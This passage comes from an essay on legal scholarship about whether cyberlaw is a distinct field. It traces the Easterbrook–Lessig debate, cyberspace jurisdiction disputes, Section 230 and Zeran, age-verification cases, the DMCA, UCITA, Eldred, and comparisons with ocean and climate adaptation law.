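2. In that mode, the browser would tell every site that the user was a minor, without revealing who the user was.
3. The site would have to block material that was harmful to minors, and could not collect identifying data beyond what it needed to answer the request.

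Two companies made 90 percent of browsers, so the government would know whom to hold responsible. The FBI could check websites by running a program that browsed in kids mode and reported what it could open. Lessig preferred this approach to digital identity cards for adults. A card that proved someone's age could also certify their name, sex or citizenship, and governments could then regulate many kinds of conduct unrelated to pornography.

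The second example was privacy. Shoppers in a physical store would notice if a guard wrote down their names and an employee timed how long they spent in each aisle, and could shop elsewhere. Online stores could collect the same information invisibly. Lessig wanted the law to give people a property right in data about themselves, so that companies would have to get consent and would look for a cheap way to do so. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, was already working on one called P3P. Users would state their preferences once, such as never giving out a credit card number, and software would negotiate with each site for them. Lessig argued that without the property right, sites would have no reason to adopt P3P, since they could take the data for free.

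Privacy scholars objected strongly to Lessig's proposed property right in personal information. Mayer-Schönberger (2008) reviews their criticisms in *Demystifying Lessig*. Pamela Samuelson pointed out that markets allocate scarce resources, but personal information is not scarce. Privacy is scarce, but people would not be trading it. Paul Schwartz noted that millions of individuals would each have to bargain alone with well-organized companies. In the second edition of *Code*, Lessig replaced the property right with enforceable contracts. Mayer-Schönberger thinks this left the main problem in place, because a society may want to protect privacy even when individuals are willing to sell it.

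Lessig's proposal is also much like Easterbrook's. Both wanted the law to make property rights clear and computers to do the bargaining, Easterbrook for copyrighted files and Lessig for personal data. Mayer-Schönberger suggests that Lessig's early years at Chicago may explain his reliance on markets.

Easterbrook and Lessig disagreed over copyright. Mark Stefik of Xerox's research center had described "trusted systems", software that could charge separately for reading a text, copying from it or sending it to a friend. This was close to what Easterbrook had asked for. Lessig objected that such software could enforce the owner's terms even where copyright law deliberately leaves readers free, as when they quote a short passage or use a work whose copyright has expired. He added that a court can refuse to enforce a contract term that conflicts with public policy, but software will carry it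 out anyway. He concluded that the law should step in when code displaces public values. This argument weakens the charge that he left everything to the market. It is also his most direct answer to Easterbrook, because it shows how private bargaining between computers might leave out those values.

### What the internet could teach other lawyers

Lessig still had to show that these examples mattered outside cyberlaw. One wider lesson he drew was about transparency. When a legislature bans something, voters know whom to blame, but people are less likely to notice a decision built into software. AOL, a leading online service in the 1990s, limited its chat rooms to 23 people. Users might assume the limit had a technical reason, although the company could just as well have chosen 230. A government that regulated through software could hide its own choices in the same way.

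His example from outside the internet was *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court upheld a rule that stopped doctors in federally funded family planning clinics from discussing abortion as a method of family planning. The government could have put up a sign opposing abortion, but patients would have recognized that as politics. When a doctor declined to discuss abortion, many patients would assume the doctor was steering them away from it. Speed bumps also regulate through architecture, but nobody is misled, because everyone knows that somebody put them there.

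The other main lesson was that governments should prefer narrow technical measures, such as kids mode, to broader ones, such as identity cards. Lessig criticized the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 as too broad because it punished people for getting around the software that protects copyrighted works even if they then used the work legally. Easterbrook had doubted that Congress needed to pass any such law. The published article adds a third lesson, about the limits of law's power over cyberspace.

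These are useful questions for anyone who writes regulations. But the Supreme Court decided *Rust* before most Americans had used the internet, so lawyers could have learned about transparency from a case about clinics. Lessig said that regulation through architecture was not new and that cyberspace differed only in degree. He made a good case that the internet illustrates a general problem unusually clearly, which may be enough to justify a course. He did not show that the rules on defamation, domain names and online contracts have much to do with one another. Under Aagaard's test, general lessons like these are an added benefit, but they do not make a subject a field.

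### No law of the steam engine

Joseph Sommer's objection in *Against Cyberlaw* went further than Easterbrook's because it applied to nearly every legal field named after a technology. The steam engine may have produced the Industrial Revolution, and through it much of late nineteenth-century tort, employment and corporate law, but there was never a "steam law". Sommer argues that law regulates how people deal with each other, so a technology usually affects it only indirectly, by changing markets, families, workplaces and other institutions. Patent law and parts of the law of evidence are the exceptions.

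A technology can transform society without creating a field of law. The cotton gin, invented in 1793, made slavery profitable again and so greatly changed American law, including through the constitutional amendments that followed the Civil War. But as Sommer says, it would be silly to call the law of race relations "the law of the cotton gin". Just-in-time manufacturing changed how factories work, but he could think of hardly any legal effects it had.

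Oil and gas law is an apparent counterexample, but Sommer attributes the separate field to the way oil and gas move underground and to the size of American landholdings, not to drilling technology. Landowners normally own the minerals under their land, but oil and gas can seep across the boundary to a neighbor's well, and ordinary property law handles that badly. If estates were much larger than the pools beneath them, oil and gas law would merge into the rest of property law.

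Sommer also thought the label "cyberlaw" could do harm. Lawyers who organize a subject around a new technology have to guess how people will use it, and legislators may write that guess into law and then find it hard to repeal. As an example of a safer approach, he pointed to the rules on bank wire transfers, which entered the Uniform Commercial Code in 1989, after banks had been making such transfers for well over a century.

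The oil and gas example suggests how cyberlaw might still be a field despite this argument. A field can form where some lasting fact repeatedly makes the ordinary rules work badly, and the internet may have such facts. For instance, a few companies now carry the speech of millions of people they do not know. Sommer conceded that an industry is a social practice and might have its own law, although he considered entertainment law a mixture of employment, intellectual property and tax law. He also accepted that software for controlling the use of copyrighted works, which Lessig warned about, was a significant and new legal problem. His argument is therefore stronger against a field defined by computers than against one defined by what people and companies do with them.

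Mayer-Schönberger criticizes Lessig on similar grounds. He reads Lessig as believing that markets drive technology and technology then shapes society, a one-way sequence that decades of research had discredited. This is a little unfair to the 1999 article, in which Lessig says that law, norms, markets and architecture all influence each other. But he set most of those influences aside to concentrate on how law and code affect the others, so the criticism is partly fair.

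### Good courses and unified fields

The law professor Ira Steven Nathenson thinks Lessig and other theorists answered the wrong question. In Nathenson's view, Easterbrook's challenge was mainly about teaching, so the right response is to show that cyberlaw belongs in law schools. Nathenson has students play lawyers in simulations on the live internet, where they must combine legal doctrine with theory, practical skills and professional values.

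That is a good answer to the first part of Easterbrook's talk, and Goldman defended survey courses on similar grounds. But it does not address the advice to lawmakers, which takes up most of the talk. A successful course also does not show that its subject is unified, since a simulated dispute over a racehorse could teach contract, tort and licensing law together too.

Law schools ignored Easterbrook's advice and kept adding cyberlaw courses. Ruhl and Salzman argue that new courses are weak evidence of a distinct legal field, because a school can offer a course on "law and anything". They reserve the phrase "law of" for subjects where outside change forces the legal system to change more fundamentally. By that standard, the typical cyberlaw course in 2005, which Kerr described as a grab bag, was closer to "law and the internet".

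Easterbrook was therefore wrong about what law schools would find worth teaching, but nobody in this dispute refuted his claim about unifying principles. Neither Lessig nor Nathenson identified a body of doctrine that covered copyright, defamation and online contracts. Lessig did give the subject a common question, how far code should be allowed to do what law does, and scholars have kept asking it. Mayer-Schönberger found in 2008 that "code is law" had become central to writing on cyberlaw, although few legal scholars had examined the idea thoroughly. A later retrospective in a journal of communication law, *Lessig, Lawrence. The Law of the Horse* (Ekstrand, 2020), begins, "Cyberlaw taught us everything, actually." An online casebook, H2O's *Case Studies in Public & Private Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, also assigns the first five pages and the last page of Lessig's article.

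The warning about prediction was partly right. Some early writers on the internet declared copyright finished because anyone could make free and perfect copies, but within a few years engineers were designing software that could control copying more tightly than the law did. Lessig's forecasts were better. He expected governments and companies to make the internet easier to control, and Mayer-Schönberger thought events such as Google's filtering of search results in China seemed to confirm this. Lessig predicted what governments and companies would want from technology, which may be easier for a lawyer to judge than what engineers will invent.

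### Newer versions from Europe

The argument reached Europe early. Lessig (2001) published a version of it, *The Law of the Horse*, in the Academy of European Law's collected courses for 1997. De Conca, an Italian scholar in Amsterdam, thinks Europeans adopted the American debate without noticing how badly it fitted their own legal systems.

De Conca starts from a 2013 lecture by the British scholar Andrew Murray, who divided cyberlawyers into two groups. "Regulatory cyberlawyers" like Murray followed Lessig in studying how to govern behavior online and borrowed heavily from philosophy and sociology. "Applied cyberlawyers" studied online defamation, privacy or commerce as problems within older fields of law. Murray complained that legislators consulted neither group and that colleagues in other fields paid them little attention. He urged cyberlawyers to stop apologizing for their subject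 and contribute to legal theory, particularly on how to preserve the rule of law online.

In the European Union, these groups also study different legal systems. Scholars of EU technology legislation may know little about how a national court would apply it, while specialists in national law may repeat work that technology scholars did decades ago. De Conca's example is a proposed EU directive on liability for harm from AI, which the European Commission has since withdrawn. It would have let courts presume that a defendant was at fault for breaking a duty "directly intended to protect against the damage". German law already ties liability to specific duties of this kind, but French law relies on a general liability clause, so French courts might have had trouble applying the rule.

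De Conca concludes that everyone in the original dispute was partly right. Easterbrook's fear of dilettantes came true, but more because lawyers borrowed carelessly from the social sciences than because they misunderstood computers. Lessig was right that the field needs a systematic approach, because new technologies keep raising similar problems and scholars who look at each one from inside a single branch of law will end up "reinventing the wheel". This is a practical argument for specialists, similar to Ruhl and Salzman's point about efficiency in food-and-drug law. It does not depend on shared doctrine, which the liability example suggests would be hard to find across Europe.

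The February 2026 essay *What lies outside the law of the horse?*, from AI, Law, and Otter Things, examines what technology law now leaves out. Criminal lawyers have to consider who is liable for automated systems, and evidence scholars how investigators handle digital records. If all of them count as technology lawyers, the label no longer distinguishes anyone. The essay calls this subject "the law of the jockey", after a remark by the Italian soccer manager Arrigo Sacchi. Asked about his lack of a professional playing career, Sacchi said he had never realized that a jockey must first have been a horse.

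"AI, Law, and Otter Things" argues that lawyers do not have to become engineers, but need enough technical literacy to recognize an obvious problem and to know when to ask an expert. This is a sensible reply to Easterbrook's worry about dilettantes, though it assumes that lawyers can tell what they do not know. The essay defines a technology lawyer as someone who puts technology, and what is distinctive about it, at the center of a legal question. Others, including the author, a former data scientist, may deal with the same technology but care more about something else, such as accountability. The definition keeps the label useful, but it classifies scholars by their interests without showing that the law they study is coherent, so it would also allow a field for scholars who put horses at the center of every question.

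## What cyberlaw scholars won and lost in courts and legislatures

The most ambitious idea in 1990s cyberlaw, that cyberspace should have its own law separate from any country's, failed almost completely. Online services got a special rule that protects them from many lawsuits, but it came from two members of Congress, not from the law schools. Scholars put much of their effort into copyright, where they mostly lost.

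### A law made by users

In *Law And Borders*, Johnson and Post (1996) argued that borders had made sense in law for four reasons. A government has power over the people inside its borders, and those people feel most of the effects of what happens there, give the government its legitimacy, and know whose rules they are under. Johnson and Post argued that the internet weakened all four connections. For example, a web page in Belgium affects Brazilians as much as one in Brazil does, and they may not know where either page is located.

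Some governments had already claimed authority over foreign websites. Minnesota's attorney general asserted the right to regulate gambling on any site that the state's residents could open. Johnson and Post replied that Singapore or Iraq could then regulate American sites on the same grounds, so every site would be subject to every country's laws at once.

Their solution was to treat cyberspace as a separate place. Nobody enters it by accident, they wrote, because people have to go through a screen and usually type a password. The operators and users of each online area would make its rules, and anyone who disliked the rules could go elsewhere. National governments would defer to those rules, much as they let churches, clubs and stock exchanges govern themselves, and as courts sometimes respect foreign law under a principle called comity.

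The proposal let governments refuse to defer to an online community's rules if those rules seriously harmed people who never visited it. Libel, fraud and copyright infringement often harm such people, so this exception could cover many of the disputes that governments cared about most. The proposal also differed from most of what environmental lawyers had sought, because it asked governments to give up power rather than use it.

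Some judges briefly sounded sympathetic to cyberlaw scholars. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court described cyberspace as "located in no particular geographical location." The same month, a federal judge in New York blocked a state law on internet content, partly because the internet operates without regard to state lines. Neither court suggested that internet users should make their own law.

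### Goldsmith's reply

Jack Goldsmith, then at the University of Chicago, published the best-known response, *Against Cyberanarchy*, in 1998. He relied on conflict of laws, the rules courts use when a dispute involves more than one state or country. He argued that Johnson, Post and other "regulation skeptics" had made three mistakes.

The first was to exaggerate how unusual the internet was. People had long dealt with people in other countries by mail and telephone. The skeptics assumed that each event should have a single location and a single governing law, but courts had abandoned that idea in the twentieth century. In one case, London reinsurers had acted legally under English law, but the Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to them because their conduct had substantial effects in the United States.

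Second, the skeptics overlooked the difference between default rules, which people can change by agreement, and mandatory rules, which they cannot. Members of an online community can agree on which jurisdiction's contract law governs them, but that agreement cannot exempt them from criminal law or bind outsiders they defame.

Their third mistake was to underestimate the available legal and technical tools. Goldsmith imagined a Seattle company that unknowingly sells a digital copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* to a customer in Singapore, where the book counts as pornography. Singapore could declare the sale illegal, but it would have trouble punishing a company with no staff or property there. Extradition normally requires that an act be a crime in both countries. Most internet users therefore had little to fear from foreign law. Singapore could still act against local buyers and internet providers,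 or require them to use filters. Filters would miss some material, but a law can work reasonably well even if some people evade it.

The skeptics' favorite example was CompuServe, an early online service. In December 1995, Bavarian officials threatened to prosecute it over discussion groups containing illegal pornography. CompuServe could not block the groups in Germany alone, so it blocked them for all its customers. Goldsmith pointed out that the company soon gave German customers blocking software and began looking for a way to filter the groups only in Germany.

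In *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"*, Post (2002) answered that the rules Goldsmith considered settled had themselves replaced older ones. Post imagined two law professors meeting in New York around 1900. One says that the telegraph will require new rules on jurisdiction. The other insists that a telegram is no different from a letter or a smoke signal, and that California has no power over acts outside its borders. Settled law supported the second professor at the time, but it later changed. Post also argued that the internet differed from the telephone because an online seller could make an offer to several million people at once, for almost nothing, and they could all reply immediately.

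A decade later, *Law in the Digital Era* (2012) supported Post's argument that scale matters with examples from copyright, privacy and free expression. This argument implies only that old rules may need revision, which is more modest than the 1996 claim that governments should let internet users replace them. The argument from scale is also a better one for cyberlaw as a field, because it fits Ruhl and Salzman's model of how new fields form.

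### Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo

The dispute soon came before a French court. France bans the sale of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo's French site did not offer any, but people in France could reach auctions of it on the company's American site. Two French organizations sued in April 2000, and the next month the court ordered Yahoo to block access to the auctions from France. Yahoo objected that it had no technical means of complying fully.

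The court appointed three experts, whom Antiques Trade Gazette's *It is possible to censor the web* names as Ben Laurie, François Wallon and Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers. The Ninth Circuit's *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre le Racisme et l'Antisemitisme* (2006) summarizes their report. Yahoo could identify about 70 percent of users in France from their internet addresses, and already did so to show them advertisements in French. Two experts thought that asking auction visitors their nationality would raise the figure to almost 90 percent. The third doubted that enough people would answer honestly. In November the court gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs a day.

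A week later, Goldsmith wrote in the *Financial Times* article *Yahoo! Brought To Earth* that the decision had destroyed the argument that websites could not know where their content went. He added that companies had themselves developed the technology for tracking this, to charge different prices in different places.

Yahoo asked a federal court in California to declare the orders unenforceable in the United States. The trial judge agreed, on free speech grounds, but the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case in 2006 without deciding that question. Six of its 11 judges voted for dismissal, three because they thought the dispute was not ready for a decision and three because they thought California courts had no power over the French organizations.

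By then Yahoo had banned items associated with violent racist groups from its auctions, including those for Americans. It made the change in early 2001 and said it had its own reasons. *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*, a review of a book that Goldsmith wrote with Tim Wu, reports that the company removed the Nazi auctions from all its servers. But the trial judge found copies of *Mein Kampf* and Nazi-era coins and stamps still for sale. The French court never collected a fine.

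The Yahoo case supports Goldsmith's view that a country can regulate a foreign website whose owner does business there, but it also gives some support to the skeptics' fear that one country's law would limit what people elsewhere could see. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court throws out Yahoo case over French web restrictions* (2006) reports that media groups had warned that enforcing such orders would reduce online speech to the "lowest common denominator". Goldsmith accepted such side effects as a normal consequence of having many countries and international trade. American courts have since agreed with him that ordinary jurisdictional rules apply online. The idea of a separate law of cyberspace is now mainly a subject for students. Rosen (2025) still assigned both sides of the debate in *CPSC 183*, a Yale course on law and technology.

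### Two congressmen and Section 230

The most important American rule about the internet came from Congress. Under the common law of defamation, a newspaper is responsible for a libel it prints, but a bookseller is usually responsible only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel. In 1991 a federal court in New York treated CompuServe like a bookseller because the company did not review what people posted. In 1995 a New York state court treated its competitor Prodigy like a newspaper because Prodigy had rules against offensive posts and tried to enforce them. Online services therefore had a legal reason not to moderate at all.

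Cox (2020) describes how this led to a statute. Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman from California, had recently agreed over lunch with Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, to look for an issue on which their colleagues had not already taken sides. Cox built his own computers and subscribed to both CompuServe and Prodigy. He preferred Prodigy's moderation and thought the court had punished the company for it.

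The Senate had voted 84 to 16 for a proposal by James Exon of Nebraska to make it a crime to post indecent material where children could see it. Cox and Wyden offered an alternative that would encourage companies and parents to block such material themselves. The House approved it in August 1995 by 420 votes to 4. House and Senate negotiators kept both proposals, and the Communications Decency Act became law in February 1996 as part of a much larger telecommunications statute.

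Cox and Wyden's part of the act is known as Section 230. *Overview of Section 230* (2021), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, explains that one provision protects services when they leave other people's content up, and another protects them when they take it down. Neither provision applies to federal crimes or copyright infringement.

Cox mentions no law professor in his account of the bill's origins. He was writing 25 years later about his own achievement and may have left out people such as Jerry Berman, a civil liberties lobbyist who had organized online companies and advocacy groups in favor of filtering by parents. But few law schools had taught cyberlaw when the House voted. The lawmakers were responding to a court decision, the Senate's bill and an industry that disliked both.

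### How *Zeran* widened the protection

Section 230 provides that a service may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of content that someone else supplies, but it does not mention distributors such as booksellers. Kenneth Zeran's lawsuit against America Online depended on that omission.

In April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, an unknown person posted a message on an AOL bulletin board advertising T-shirts with jokes about the attack. It gave Zeran's home telephone number in Seattle. Zeran had nothing to do with the message, and he could not change his number because he used it for his business. He complained to AOL, which promised to remove the message, but more messages appeared. By the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for responding too slowly and argued that, once it knew about the messages,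 it had the same responsibility as a bookseller who knows that a book is libelous.

Chief Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson rejected this argument in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), writing for the federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia. He reasoned that distributors are a type of publisher, since nobody can commit libel without publishing something, and that the distinction affects only what a plaintiff has to prove. He added that when a service learns of a harmful message, deciding whether to keep it is a publisher's decision.

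Wilkinson also reasoned that if services became liable once someone complained, they would have to investigate each complaint quickly and decide whether the message was libelous. They could be sued for leaving a message up but not for taking it down, so they would tend to remove anything that anyone complained about. Services that looked for harmful messages themselves would find more of them and so face more liability, which would discourage the moderation that Congress wanted.

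The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc* records that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 1998 and that many other federal courts adopted Wilkinson's reading. Critics thought he had gone too far. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues that he found a broad free-speech purpose in a law meant to encourage companies to screen out adult content. The wording could be read either way, because Congress had used a term from libel law without saying whether it included distributors. Wilkinson's practical argument was stronger, though his ruling let people like Zeran sue only the anonymous prankster.

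The legal scholarship that influenced *Zeran* came from tort law, not cyberlaw. Wilkinson relied on *Prosser and Keeton*, the standard treatise on torts, for the point that distributors are publishers. Yet the decision produced a doctrine specific to the internet. A website that ignores a warning about a libelous post usually cannot be liable, although a bookstore can be if it ignores a warning about a libelous book. Lawyers could not derive that difference from general tort law, so *Zeran* gives them a better reason to treat the internet separately than most of the arguments against Easterbrook did.

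### Section 230 after 30 years

Congress has rarely changed Section 230, though in 2018 it reduced the law's protection in cases about sex trafficking. The Supreme Court agreed to consider whether Section 230 covers recommendations by algorithms but decided *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) without answering the question.

A federal appeals court in Philadelphia did answer, in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok recommended a video of people choking themselves until they passed out. The court let part of her mother's lawsuit continue because it considered the recommendation TikTok's own speech, not just a user's. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court had said the Constitution can protect a platform's choices about what to display. *Anderson* is hard to reconcile with *Zeran*, because Wilkinson had wanted to protect choices about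 what to publish.

The rule was still in force in February 2026, but lawyers were challenging it in several ways. The Daily Journal's *The law that built the internet and continues to test the courts* (2026) described lawsuits that blamed social media companies for addictive algorithms. Suing over a product's design is a way around Section 230 because the plaintiff blames the company's choices rather than its users' posts. The article also reported that reform had stalled in Congress despite support from both parties.

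Some scholars told the *Daily Journal* that a law meant for new companies had become a weapon for dominant ones. Jess Miers, a law professor who supports Section 230, worried instead about small companies. At a Cato Institute meeting that month, she said the law was supposed to guarantee protection to any website that hosted other people's content, but no longer did (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Scholars had played little part in creating Section 230, but by this stage they were important in the debate over it.

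### Age checks, from *Reno* to *Paxton*

Exon's half of the Communications Decency Act lasted 16 months. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups challenged it, and in *Reno v. ACLU* the Supreme Court struck down its ban on indecent and "patently offensive" material. The Court held that the ban was vague and kept too much lawful speech from adults. Websites had a legal defense if they checked visitors' ages, but most could not afford to, and no reliable method existed for chat rooms and newsgroups. The Court also refused to limit the internet to the weaker constitutional protection it had given broadcasting.

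This was an important victory for civil liberties lawyers. Academic influence is clearest in Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's separate opinion, which agreed with only part of the result. Citing an article by Lessig, O'Connor wrote that programmers could build barriers in cyberspace and use them to check people's identities. If that technology became common, governments might be able to set aside adults-only areas online, as cities do with zoning.

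Congress tried again in 1998 with a narrower law aimed at commercial websites. In 2004 the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep it on hold because filters on home computers would probably protect children with less harm to adults' speech. For the next two decades, lawyers generally assumed that mandatory age checks for online pornography were unconstitutional.

In 2023 Texas required age checks on any commercial website where more than a third of the content was sexual material harmful to minors. Visitors could prove their age with government identification or data such as mortgage records. The pornography industry's trade association sued, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*.

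The outcome depended largely on how strictly the Court reviewed the law. Under strict scrutiny, which it had applied in 2004, a state must show that no less restrictive method would work. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, applied the more lenient intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that because Texas could keep minors away from this material, it could also require proof of age, which burdened adults only incidentally. He said the earlier federal laws were different because they were bans that allowed age checks only as a defense, and he noted how much the internet had changed since the 1990s. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that strict scrutiny should apply because the law directly burdened speech that adults had a right to see.

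*Paxton* did not overrule *Reno*, but it removed much of the protection that lawyers had thought *Reno* gave to adult websites. That protection had rested partly on the state of technology, which O'Connor had expected to change. Texas also made adults prove their age, the approach Lessig had warned against.

### Digital locks and the copyright act of 1998

Copyright scholars were better organized. In 1995 a Clinton administration working group proposed banning devices that could defeat the technical locks on digital works. The law professor Peter Jaszi helped form the Digital Future Coalition, which united teachers, libraries and electronics companies against the plan, and Congress did not pass it. The administration then sought an international treaty. The treaty that countries agreed on in December 1996 required "adequate legal protection" for digital locks but left the details to each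 country.

Sixty-two copyright law professors objected in writing to the bill that became the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, arguing that it would regulate devices instead of infringement. They called this "paracopyright" because it went beyond what copyright normally covered. Congress passed the act anyway in 1998. The act makes it illegal to break a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, even for a lawful use, and to distribute tools for doing so.

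Opponents did win a concession from the House Commerce Committee, which quoted the professors' letter in its report and added a provision letting officials exempt particular uses every three years. Libraries and electronics companies had also lobbied hard, so the professors were not solely responsible for it. The exemptions cover breaking a lock but not distributing the tools to do so, so they do little for people without technical skills.

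Court challenges to the ban failed. Kathleen Sullivan, then dean of Stanford Law School, represented a hacker magazine that had published a program for unlocking DVDs. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York agreed with Sullivan that computer code could be speech, but upheld the ban because Congress was regulating what the program did, not what it expressed. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit rejected another free speech challenge, brought by a computer security researcher.

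A separate part of the 1998 act protects online services from liability for their users' copyright infringement, but normally only if they remove material after the owner complains. A year earlier, Wilkinson had called such a system unworkable for libel. An American website may therefore ignore a complaint about libel but risks a lawsuit if it ignores one about a pirated song. This difference owes more to lobbying than to any general principle of cyberlaw, because copyright owners had the political strength to demand such a system and people like Zeran did not.

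### A model law for software contracts

Scholars had more success stopping a law than writing one. The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, or UCITA, began as a proposed addition to the Uniform Commercial Code, alongside Llewellyn's Article 2. Its main drafter, Raymond Nimmer, was a law professor at the University of Houston.

UCITA would have made it easier to enforce software licenses that customers saw only after paying. Opponents feared that companies would use these licenses to ban critical reviews, or to stop programmers from studying how a product worked. Early versions also let a seller disable a customer's software remotely during a dispute. Berkeley's technology law center held a conference on the draft in 1998. Many intellectual property professors criticized the draft, as did libraries, consumer groups, about two dozen state attorneys general and large companies that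 bought a lot of software.

The American Law Institute, which shares responsibility for the commercial code, withdrew from the project in 1999. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, went ahead without it. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted UCITA, both in 2000. Several other states passed laws to protect their residents from it, and the commission stopped promoting it in 2003.

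Software companies lost less than this suggests. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court had already enforced a license that came inside a software box, because the buyer could have returned the product after reading it. Easterbrook, who gave his "law of the horse" talk the same year, based the opinion on ordinary contract law. Many courts followed it, so sellers got much of what UCITA had promised, without a special statute for computer information.

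### Lessig at the Supreme Court

Law professors also began to take part regularly in Supreme Court cases. Menell counts one copyright case before 1990 in which a law professor filed a brief as an outside adviser to the Court. Since then, law professors have filed more than 70 such briefs in 20 copyright cases, with over 1,000 signatures. Menell, who disagrees with many of these scholars, describes a wide gap between how most of them read the law and how judges rule. *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003) is a clear example.

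In 1998 Congress extended most copyrights by 20 years, including those on existing works. Eric Eldred, who published old books free on the internet, had planned to add works from 1923 and later, but the extension prevented him. Lessig and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Center took his case. The Constitution lets Congress grant copyrights for "limited Times" to promote progress. Lessig argued that the limit meant nothing if Congress could keep extending it, and that a longer copyright could not encourage an author to write a book that already existed. Seventeen economists, including Milton Friedman and Ronald Coase, filed a brief supporting Eldred.

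Lessig lost by seven votes to two. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out that Congress had applied copyright extensions to existing works since 1831, and held that the Court should not second-guess Congress's judgment about what would promote progress. She also reasoned that a longer term did not need stricter review because copyright law already protected free speech through rules such as fair use.

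In an article the next year, Lessig blamed himself for arguing the case on constitutional logic. An experienced Supreme Court lawyer had advised him to show the justices how much harm the extension did. At the hearing, Justice Anthony Kennedy said he saw no evidence that such extensions had held back progress, and Lessig replied he was not making an empirical claim. Better evidence might have persuaded a justice or two, but Lessig needed three more votes, and the long history of extensions would still have counted against him.

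The movement behind the case continued after the case ended. Congress did not extend copyright again when the added 20 years ran out, and on January 1, 2019, books, films and songs from 1923 entered the public domain in the United States.

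## Proposed legal fields that stalled or took another form

Environmental law and cyberlaw both became established in American law schools, so comparing them only with each other cannot show which of their features mattered. Other subjects also had new problems, capable scholars and calls for a unified body of law, but they developed differently. Ocean law is still fragmented, and climate adaptation law has mostly remained within older fields. Health law is large and well established, though its scholars disagree about what unifies it. A leading advocate of robotics law now argues for a broader field of law and technology.

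### Ocean law

American ocean law developed one industry at a time. Fishing, fish farming, shipping, mining, oil and gas, and marine mammal protection each have their own rules. The marine ecologist Larry Crowder and colleagues, whom Ruhl and Salzman quote, found that these rules could settle conflicts within an industry but not between industries. For example, the officials who limit a fishing fleet's catch do not decide where companies may drill for oil in the same waters.

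By 2013 two national commissions had reported that ocean ecosystems faced a combination of threats and needed more focused law. Congress still did not combine the roughly 140 statutes that govern the oceans. Ruhl and Salzman blame entrenchment. They advise anyone who wants a new legal field to think about it early, because decisions made under an old system make that system harder to leave.

Nuisance law was centuries old when Congress largely replaced it as a way of controlling pollution, so the age of existing laws cannot alone explain why ocean law has not been unified. Ocean law may be harder to change because of who would lose power. Judges had little reason to hold on to pollution cases, and in *Boomer* they asked government to take over. Unifying ocean law would mean taking power from some of the 20 or so federal agencies involved, and from the congressional committees and industries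 that work with them. President Obama tried to get around this in 2010 with an executive order creating a National Ocean Council to coordinate the agencies, but President Trump revoked the order in 2018.

Ocean law has the signs of recognition that scholars can produce themselves. The University of Maine's law school publishes the *Ocean and Coastal Law Journal*, the University of Mississippi houses the National Sea Grant Law Center, and teachers can choose from several casebooks. But no statute unites the separate programs, and courts have no general doctrine for choosing between competing uses of the sea. Maritime law, which governs ships and shipping, is a much older field with its own rules, so lawyers can build a field around activity at sea if they define it narrowly enough.

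### The coastal city test

Climate adaptation means coping with the effects of climate change rather than cutting the emissions that cause it. By 2013 several scholars expected adaptation to need a new body of law. Ruhl and Salzman tested that expectation on an imaginary American coastal city with a busy harbor, a wildlife refuge, an offshore fishery, and farms that depend partly on melting mountain snow. They assumed higher temperatures, rising seas, and less rain but heavier storms. They chose a plausible worst case to make the argument for a new field as strong as possible.

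Climate change would barely affect most legal fields. If a contractor rigged the bidding for a seawall, for example, prosecutors would treat it like bid-rigging on a subway project. But six fields depend heavily on how nature behaves, and Ruhl and Salzman considered how climate change could disrupt each field and how the field could adapt.

| Field | Possible disruption | How the field could adapt |
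|---|---|---|
| Environmental law | Species leave the refuges meant to protect them | Manage refuges for overall biodiversity, not particular species |
| Water law | Supplies change more than existing water rights allow for | Add special rules for extreme drought and allow water markets |
| Land use law | Pressure grows to restrict coastal building and develop inland | Add special zoning rules for threatened areas |
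| Agricultural law | Farmers want more freedom to use pesticides | Help farms change their practices, under government supervision |
| Insurance law | Insurers and customers dispute who pays for climate damage | Revise policies gradually and let courts interpret them |
| Shoreline property law | Rising water blurs the line between public and private land | Add special boundary rules within existing doctrine |

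Ruhl and Salzman expected existing legal fields to change in response to climate change, perhaps with a good deal of conflict, but not to collapse. Environmental lawyers had dealt with eroding beaches, wildfires and invasive species for decades, and the Endangered Species Act already covered polar bears threatened by a warming climate. Ruhl and Salzman therefore predicted that, unless somebody intervened, climate change adaptation would remain a "law of the horse", a topic handled by existing fields rather than a field of its own.

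They saw more trouble in how the fields would interact. For example, San Francisco could raise its levees, make its buildings more resilient, ban construction in low-lying areas, or abandon some neighborhoods. If people moved inland, the city would have to supply them with water and still provide health services to those who stayed. Large numbers of Americans might also move from hot or dry regions to other parts of the country, and no existing field deals with that. Two other scholars, Robert Verchick and Abby Hall, had found that few federal agencies thought much about adaptation, because each considered it someone else's problem.

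Ruhl and Salzman's solution was an overlay field, which adds procedures or aims across existing fields without replacing their rules. It would ask officials in every field to reduce the harm people were exposed to, help communities recover from harm they could not avoid, and share the benefits fairly. Ruhl and Salzman offered several ways to enforce this without choosing between them:

- Agencies could prepare something like NEPA's environmental impact statement, but also covering social and economic effects.
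- States could make cities adopt adaptation plans and then follow them when deciding on land use, water and public health.
- The federal government could pay states to write such plans and promise not to act against them, as it does for coastal land under the Coastal Zone Management Act.
- Citizens could sue agencies that ignored the three goals.

### Environmental justice as a model

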